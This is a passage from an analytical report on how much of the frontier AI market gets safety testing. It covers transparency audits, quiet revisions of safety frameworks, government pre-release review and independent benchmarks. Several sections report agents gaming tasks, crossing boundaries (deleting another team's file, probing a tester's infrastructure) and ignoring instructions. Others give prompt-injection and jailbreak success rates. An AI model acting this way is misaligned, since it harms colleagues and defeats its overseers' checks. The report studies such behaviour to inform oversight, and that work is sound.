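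*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), which is broader in scope, also found a decline. The average company's transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the drop may reflect changes to the index rather than less disclosure. Consistent with the other audits, companies tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but were weaker on explaining their methods, making results reproducible and involving third parties.

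### Whether anyone outside the company tested the model

An outsider can either test a model directly or check the developer's own tests. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company had arranged a truly independent check of its own tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had partners that tested models directly, though OpenAI and DeepMind offered to pay theirs. Other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. Industry also funds CIR, so payment alone doesn't settle whether a tester is independent, but the Panel's open meetings make undue influence easier to spot.

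Ghosh and colleagues assembled a collection of 49,865 pairings of a model and a benchmark. Only 1.8% had results from more than one party, so it is rarely possible to compare two parties' results. Outsiders had tested more than 1.8% of the pairings, because in many cases the single party was an outsider. Only 0.8% of the pairings on safety benchmarks had results from developers alone. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold.

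| Sample | A card exists | It covers safety | It reports a test for a particular danger | Others could rerun the test | Outsiders also tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 open-weight models (Chae and colleagues) | 99.6% | 75% | At most about 51%, for weapons hazards | Not counted | Not counted |
| 14 image and video generators (Kale and colleagues) | 64% | Not counted | 21% for explicit content, 14% for child abuse | Not counted | Not counted |
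| 100 existing cards (Mamirov and colleagues) | All, by design | About 65% | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| 30 agents (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*) | Not counted | Not counted | 13% for any agent-specific safety evaluation | Not counted | Not counted |
| Nine companies (Future of Life Institute) | Not counted | Not counted | Five of nine with a passing grade | Not counted | Leaders only; almost no independent review |
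| 50,461 benchmark results (Ghosh and colleagues) | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | 3.5% | Not measurable from these data |

Coverage falls from left to right in each sample with figures for more than one step. The rows count different things, so figures from different rows can't be combined into a single sequence. For example, multiplying the 75% for open-weight models by the 3.5% for benchmark results would not give a meaningful rate.

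### Weighting models by use

All of these figures measure simple coverage. To calculate use-weighted coverage, we would need each model's share of use, which developers of closed models rarely publish, as Reuel and colleagues point out. For open-weight models, downloads are the nearest substitute.

The difference between the two kinds of coverage depends on whether popular models are more likely to be covered:

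$$C_w = C + \rho\,\sigma_r\,\frac{\sigma_u}{\bar{u}}$$

Here $C$ and $C_w$ are simple and use-weighted coverage, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a model's use and whether it is covered. The term $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of coverage, which is about 0.43 when 75% of models are covered, and $\sigma_u/\bar{u}$ is the standard deviation of use divided by average use. If use and coverage are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and the two measures are equal.

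Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a model's card contained, so the correlation was weaker than 0.1 in either direction. If the correlation with having any safety content is no stronger, and the standard deviation of downloads is three times the average, download-weighted coverage would be within about 13 points of the unweighted figure, or between 62% and 88%. The assumed standard deviation is a guess, though plausible in a market with a few very popular models.

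CIR gives priority to common ingredients, but nobody does the same for popular open-weight models. The amount of safety content in a model card depends mostly on the developer's habits. Meta and Google write more of it than Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models make up 19% of the 500.

Only a conditional estimate is possible for the whole market, including closed models. If the five companies with a passing grade for risk assessment are covered and the other four are not, simple coverage is five out of nine, or 56%, and use-weighted coverage is the five companies' combined share of use. If Chinese models and Mistral's accounted for 10% of use among the nine, use-weighted coverage would be 90%, and if they accounted for 40%, it would be 60%. The dominance of GPT, Claude and Gemini among widely used agents points to the upper part of that range. But a company that runs a Chinese open-weight model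 on its own servers does not have to disclose how much it uses the model, so the true share of such models could be well above what public data suggest.

A failing grade may also understate how much testing Chinese companies do. China's binding rules require security assessments before some AI services launch, so the country's developers may see less need for voluntary public commitments, the Future of Life Institute cautions. A count of published cards does not include assessments filed with a regulator. But no binding national rule in China yet explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models, so these assessments may not include the tests that the experts were looking for.

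### Models that companies use internally

Audits of system cards count only models that the public can use. Developers also use models internally before release, and may never release some of them. An unreleased model has no public card and is not in the denominator, so leaving it untested does not lower any coverage figure. The experimental OpenAI models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would presumably have been missing from every audit described here.

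Internal use can be riskier than public use in some respects. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data and evaluating other models. A faulty or compromised model doing this work could distort safety research or corrupt the training of later models. Developers have disclosed some of this use. Anthropic, for example, has said that its staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development.

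A model can also count as covered on its release date after the company has used it internally for months without an outside test. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

California's law and the EU's code of practice both address internal use of AI models, but Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what developers should disclose about it. They propose that companies report, among other things, how long models work without human direction and what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Developers may object that this would reveal their research strategy or push rivals to automate faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the details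 to regulators or trusted outsiders. There is some precedent for such access. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Safety frameworks that change without notice

Many developers have also published a safety framework, which sets out the tests they intend to run and how they will respond to the results. An auditor can calculate the share of these tests that the company carried out. But the company decides which tests the framework includes, so if it promised ten and ran eight, it can raise its score from 80% to 100% by removing the other two.

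*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers change their commitments without telling readers. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment required, such as its scope or the threshold that triggers it, and then checked whether a reader of the developer's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

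The eight revisions for which companies had published an account contained 392 material changes. For 118 of these (30%), the account did not mention even the general topic. For another 134, it named the topic but not what had changed or in which direction. Together, these unexplained changes make up 64% of the total. xAI published no account of the other four revisions.

The 30% figure is the more reliable one. Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were versions of Claude, whose developer is one of the companies studied. Two Claude models that had not done the original coding agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether an account mentioned a change at all, but only 76% of the time when they also had to decide whether the mention was specific enough.

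About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 commitments that developers added to their frameworks are included, that share falls to 48% of all material changes. On the 64% measure, developers made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Some of the weakened commitments concerned the tests themselves. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access, but the next version of its framework kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Its list of twelve changes did not mention this. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research partly by the example of doubling the pace of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders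 lost a number they could have checked, as they did when the Panel dropped its 4 ppm limit for MI.

California now requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days. By the measure that gave 64% overall, the share of silent changes was 60% for revisions before the law took effect and 67% for those after it. The difference means little because one group has only three revisions and the other five. A justification can explain why a framework changed without listing every change.

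A marked-up copy of the old text lists the changes, and Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found that the copy marked all five of its material changes. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's account of that revision does not mention 27 of its 86 material changes at all.

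## The record of government and outside testing, and what followed from it

The Panel's nearest counterpart in AI is CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests models by agreement with their developers. Both judge other people's products, depend on what companies volunteer, and have no power to stop a sale. But the Panel publishes the evidence behind its conclusions, while CAISI has published so little that outsiders can't work out what share of frontier models it has tested.

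### What CAISSI has tested

Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. Meta was not among them. NIST, the centre's parent institute, announced the agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and added that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary.

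The centre concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Developers often supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often a filter blocks a response.

By 5 May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST did not name the models, give any results, or say how many models the five developers had released without a government test. The agreements cover assessments both before and after release, so some of the evaluations may have come too late to affect a launch.

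The total number of models that could have been tested is unknown, so 40 evaluations could represent almost any level of coverage. Suppose the five developers had released 40 major models between them since 2024. Coverage would be 100% if each evaluation was of a different model, but only 25% if the centre tested ten models four times each, once for each of its three main risks and once after release. Forty is also only about 0.7% of the 5,816 models in the collection that Ghosh and colleagues assembled. The counts of cosmetic ingredients had the same problem, but critics could at least look up which ingredients the Panel had reviewed. Outsiders generally can't find out whether CAISI has tested a particular model unless the developer mentions it.

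### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a second federal route for testing models before release. A law firm's account on Mondaq traced the order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a three-part process.

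1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for a model's hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it and so count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building would be covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
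3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day would still comply with the order's wording. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

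The order's benchmarks measure only hacking, which is narrower than CAISSI's remit. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order does not mention CAISSI, but it gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the head of NIST.

When the NSA's director designates a model as "covered", the director decides only that it is powerful enough for the government and its partners to see it early. The Panel, by contrast, rules on safety. The order sets no standard that a model must meet before the public can use it, and under its third section it cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or preclearance. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed a licence anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

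### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that several large technology companies travelled to Washington on 4 August to go through the framework, but that the White House had no plans to publish the text. The White House still had not published it when CBS News asked about it in September.

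Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that people briefed on the meetings described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that neither condition was clearly defined. A month later, one of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". It was also unclear who would review the models.

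The framework excludes open models, so its denominator would include none of the 500 open-weight models that Chae and colleagues audited. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, which is an argument for the exclusion but also a reason to test open models before release.

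Outsiders also don't know how the framework treats a model that changes. An article in Tech Policy Press pointed out that inexpensive adjustments after training can change a model's capabilities, and argued that reviewers should watch for them. A cosmetics company must at least update its product listing when it changes a formula.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) says the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects that the executive is using rules that neither Congress nor the public has seen to decide which products companies may release. The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), subtitled "Very partly",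 reports that they revealed very little.

The nonprofit then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 documents it had found, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described as an agreement in September. The government still had to supply an index of the documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the index, which lists three things.

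- The framework itself, a seven-page file dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The dates run from 25 June to 17 September.

The 28 messages are the best public evidence that companies have used the process. The earliest is dated five weeks before the framework was finished. That was the day before OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to users the government had vetted, so some of the messages may concern that release. They don't show how many models were covered, though, because one model could account for all 28.

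The government argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. The second argument seems reasonable. The first is harder to reconcile with earlier reporting. The government used the exemption for classified information, but in August *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and the framework was not. Officials may have classified the text later, or the report may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

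| What an outsider can see | The Panel | CAISSI's agreements | The federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is up for review | A priority list, a year ahead | Not published | Not published |
| How reviewers decide | Four defined verdicts | General areas of risk | Classified benchmarks and threshold |
| The evidence | Summaries of studies, including companies' unpublished ones | Little, and nothing recent | None |
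| The result | A report on each ingredient or group | A total of more than 40 by May 2026 | None |

Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from the questions. But a list of tested models and test dates would not help an attacker much and would be enough to calculate coverage.

### Releases that changed

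A test can also be judged by what people do with the result. Safety concerns changed three releases in 2026, and government testing played a different part in each.

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, arguing that it posed too great a threat to cybersecurity. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traced the June order to the decision not to release the model publicly.

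The restriction was voluntary, probably expensive, and based on the company's own judgement. That judgement is weak evidence of danger by itself, because a company gets attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell, but the June order suggests that officials shared at least some of the concern.

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, was released and then withdrawn. The US government and the British institute were among those who tested its safeguards before the launch in June. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that Anthropic also said officials had assured it the model was safe. Days after the launch, another private company reported a way around the safeguards, and the government issued the export-control directive that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone.

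Fable 5 came back about three weeks later with new safeguards, which limited what it could do and passed requests to weaker models more often. A company's finding after the launch prompted these changes. None of the official testing beforehand had prevented the release. The government published no evaluation to justify the directive, and Londoño wrote that its case rested on verbal evidence.

In the third case, GPT-5.6, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release the models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government knows whether a test result prompted that pressure.

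None of the three is a public example of a CAISSI evaluation changing a release. There may be private examples. NIST described the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", and a developer that fixed a problem before launch would have little reason to advertise it. EWG could check cosmetics' ingredient lists against the Panel's verdicts, but nobody can do the equivalent for CAISSI because both the findings and the fixes are private.

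### Whether the testing is still voluntary

Critics with very different politics have concluded that federal testing is not voluntary in practice. Londoño called it "a licensing system in disguise". The progressive Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the Fable 5 episode may have been a preview of how the administration's regulation would work.

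Londoño notes that nothing in the June order suggested the government would use export controls against a model, yet it did so within two weeks. OpenAI held back its own release the same month. Londoño argues that a developer watching this would conclude that the government can hurt it at any time, through export rules or by declaring it a supply-chain risk, and so would submit to whatever tests officials asked for. Londoño considers this worse in some respects than formal approval, which would at least come with published criteria and a way to appeal.

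The Fable 5 case supports only part of Londoño's argument. It suggests that taking part in testing gives a company little protection, but it is poor evidence that the government punishes companies that refuse, because Anthropic had not refused. A government that learns of a new flaw after a launch also has a decent reason to act, whatever its earlier testers concluded. The GPT-5.6 case supports the argument better, because OpenAI changed its plans without any formal order.

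It is also doubtful that the directive would have survived a challenge. A blog essay for the Harvard Law Review described export rules as a strained fit. One difficulty is that a model's future outputs do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department itself holds that potential access to something is not the same as releasing it. The department could have tried listing the models themselves as controlled items, but the category that would have covered their weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. None of this helped Anthropic much, and it negotiated privately with the White House to get the restrictions lifted. A company losing sales every day may prefer that to a court case even if it expects to win.

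The government holds that participation is voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, presents it as a partnership with industry, in contrast to the previous administration's "top-down regulatory approach". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office wrote the October refusal, warned against overregulation and called for closer collaboration with companies (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*).

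Both accounts could be right, since a company can be legally free to refuse and still be afraid to. The pressure may even improve coverage. It falls on the few developers that the White House contacts, and their models probably account for most use, so coverage weighted by use could be high even if most models go untested. But the pressure lasts only as long as officials stay interested. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October Senators Cantwell and Rounds, one from each party, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent testing.

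### Who directs the government's testers

CAISI takes no money from the companies it tests, which is an advantage over the Panel, but its independence from politicians is less certain. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

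Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry. Others quoted in the same article said an office closer to the president might get more attention and money. The office's budget is only $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since.

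The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This matters more for independence than the reporting line does, because outsiders could notice a softened finding if CAISSI published it, much as campaigners read the Panel's reports and complain about them. The centre's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. CAISSI needs nobody's permission to test a model like that or to publish results that reflect badly on its developer.

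Its remit may pull in two directions as well. Besides testing American models, NIST gives the centre the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. A bad result for an American model would be a gift to a foreign regulator. (CIR is in a similar position, with a trade association that both pays for reviews and lobbies on cosmetics law.)

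The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation proposes bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, since they already hold security clearances and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would require the government to reveal its benchmarks.

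Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget but no firmer right to test. It took part in the work on Fable 5, but three months later Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. The June order may be part of the reason, because it gives the US government access before "other trusted partners", which would put the institute second at best. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

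Losing a second tester would matter even if CAISSI does good work. Ghosh and colleagues found that different organisations often report different scores for the same model, and with only one government tester nobody would see the disagreement. In cosmetics, the European committee's stricter opinion on the preservative MI showed more about the Panel's tolerance for risk than any count of its reviews did.

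### Private testers and levels of assurance

Private evaluators often depend on developers for both access and pay. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments use only public information and products. They add that when a developer does grant deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence when the test happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the result.

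The public record can become misleading even if evaluators in that position are honest. If a tester publishes an unwelcome finding, the developer can choose another tester next time, and over time the record will come mostly from testers whose findings suit developers. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that prevent developers from choosing testers for favorable results. They also want new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

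Their main proposal, published in January 2026, is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels do not rate how well the developer did.

| Level | What an auditor can establish | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
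| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The best outside testing of frontier models today therefore ranks at the lowest level of the scale. The Panel would not rank much higher on a similar scale, because it also relies on what companies choose to submit.

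The levels would make coverage figures more informative, because each figure would have to come with a level. Without one, a claim that outsiders had tested 80% of frontier models could mean 80% at AAL-1 and none at AAL-2. CIR's percentages come with no measure of how thorough each review was.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models. An auditor who saw how a developer uses its models internally could have looked at the kind of experimental system that attacked Hugging Face. Their published definition of frontier models, which sets the scope of audits and is open to dispute, covers models no more than a year behind the state of the art.

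One reason for caution about the proposal is that several of its 48 authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems, and might gain from a larger market for audits. According to the paper, not every author endorses all of it. More importantly, companies may have little incentive to let auditors in. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will demand audits, and they propose a supervisory body to discipline auditors who do poor work. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, which could create demand sooner.

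But a yearly audit may not be frequent enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model can make findings misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If a developer changed its model every two months, and each change voided the previous findings, a yearly audit would cover the model for only two months of the year. The Panel can wait 15 years to reopen a review because glycerin stays the same. Some findings about AI companies would also last longer, such as who has the authority to delay a release. Under the proposal, auditors would check those less often, while software would monitor the models continuously.

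## Tests of released AI systems: what differences between models say about coverage

Leaving a model untested might not matter if untested models behave about as well as tested ones, or if testing one model reveals so much about its close relatives that nobody needs to test them separately. Counts of system cards and government tests can't show whether either is true. Since 2025, several outside testers have run groups of released models through the same tasks, which gives some evidence on both.

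### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

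An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. An agent's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

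| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

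The small differences near the top may be luck. An agent that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 20% divided by 25, or 0.8%, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result could come from one bad run. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is close to Gemini 4 Neon's score. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%.

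The scenarios presumably all give the agent an opportunity to cheat, so 62.8% is not the share of everyday jobs on which Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat.

Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

The tracker's coverage is also incomplete. Of the 78 models it reports on, 54 (69%) have a score for safeguards against chemical misuse, but only 20 (26%) have a cheating score. A model can therefore have a public safety report from an independent tester but no result for the danger a particular buyer cares about.

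### One developer, very different models

Google DeepMind made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Flash cheated almost eight times as often. Someone who tested only Neon and assumed the result held for all Gemini models would have underestimated Flash's cheating rate by 55 percentage points. The two models belong to different generations, and Google uses the Flash name for its faster, cheaper models, so we can't tell from this comparison whether age, size or training made the difference.

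Models from the same generation have more similar cheating rates, but they are still not interchangeable. The Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. Applying the newer model's result to Opus 5, which some customers may still be using, would have understated how often it cheated.

A shared brand is therefore not enough to justify read-across between AI models. The Panel at least groups ingredients by chemical structure, whereas outsiders usually can't see how similar two closed models are. Grades for whole companies have the same weakness. For example, the Future of Life Institute's C+ for Google DeepMind's testing would have given no warning about Gemini 3.8 Flash.

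Measured coverage also depends on whether an audit counts model families or individual models. Gray Swan has tested at least five Gemini models: 3.8 Flash and the Neon, Hydrogen, Carbon and Argon versions of Gemini 4. If it had tested only Neon, coverage would have been 100% with Gemini counted as one item, but 20% with the five models counted separately.

A model's safety record also depends on the hazard. Gray Swan tests for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The newest Gemini models did very well on this test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, puts the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. (Nvidia is also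 Gray Swan's partner on 12 further benchmarks, so the partnership has evidently not spared it an embarrassing score.)

### Why the ranking can't show that evaluation works

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places in the cheating test. Gray Swan's scores measure only behaviour, so they aren't enough to conclude that models behave better when their developers evaluate them carefully. To find out, somebody would first have to look up what the developer of each of the 20 models had tested and published before release.

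Even if every model with a low score had a thorough system card and every model with a high score had none, that would not show that testing caused the low scores. A developer with more money and staff can both train its models better and test them more. Good behavior could also lead to more disclosure, because a developer whose model behaves well risks less by publishing the results. A stronger study would test one model before and after its developer responded to a bad result, using tasks the developer had never seen.

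The same limits apply to the *AI Security Leaderboard* from the research organisation FAR.AI, which compared models' safeguards instead of cheating. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, under identical conditions, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood attacks, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

There is better evidence that testing by a developer does not guarantee good behaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the British institute looked for cheating by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its own cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network without breaking the task's rules. Another AI model then read the record of each run and flagged any rule-breaking.

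All five models tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. The institute ran 475 tests per model, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs. The cheating figures are minimums because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts.

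Common ways of cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's infrastructure. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, and AISI took this as a sign that training matters more than raw ability. If so, a developer can't assume that its next model will cheat less just because it is more capable.

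### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models are a useful case because some of their developers have published little or nothing about safety. In September 2025, CAISI made one of the first large comparisons, testing three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

The DeepSeek models did much worse on security. Agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. With a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

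The announcement has an obvious political slant. It quotes the Commerce Secretary's view that "American AI dominates", and the centre's job includes promoting American AI. But the gaps are large, and others could try to reproduce the failures on models anyone can download.

DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month. Leaving out DeepSeek would therefore lower coverage more if models were weighted by use than if each model counted equally.

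CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a less one-sided result. The model's Chinese developer had reported its coding performance but no results for cyber capabilities, safeguards or the security of agents. GLM-5.2 did not fail in all of these areas, which suggests that missing evaluations are not a reliable sign of bad behaviour.

The testers tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking agents on GLM-5.2, picked the best one for each situation, and never succeeded. When they used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones. It also refused most of a set of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking.

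The result was worse on biology, where GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although less often than other Chinese ones. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals, so the test measures only how easily someone can misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts alone.

These two comparisons suggest that when a model has no published evaluations, nobody outside the company can tell which of its safeguards are weak until somebody tests them, though such a model is not necessarily dangerous. CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, a month after Z.ai released the model on 16 June.

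GLM-5.2 had a successor, GLM-5.3, by October. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best performance the firm had recorded from an openly available model. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The July assessment was still accurate for GLM-5.2, but anyone who had moved to GLM-5.3 needed a new test.

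### The same model in different setups

Even a single version of a model can score very differently depending on the test setup. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 measures ability rather than safety, but developers use ability tests to decide whether a model is dangerous. If a test of hacking or bioweapons knowledge were equally sensitive to setup, a developer that used only the standard one could miss a capability that a determined user would find.

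How often models cheat depends heavily on the wording of their instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The third listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the first set to 8.5% under the third.

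A developer could honestly publish either number for the same set of models. The wording also changed how models cheated, with fewer web searches and more probing of the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning, but that finding is shaky because the study's 1,518 runs work out to only one per combination of model, task and wording. One more instance of cheating would raise a model's rate by more than four points.

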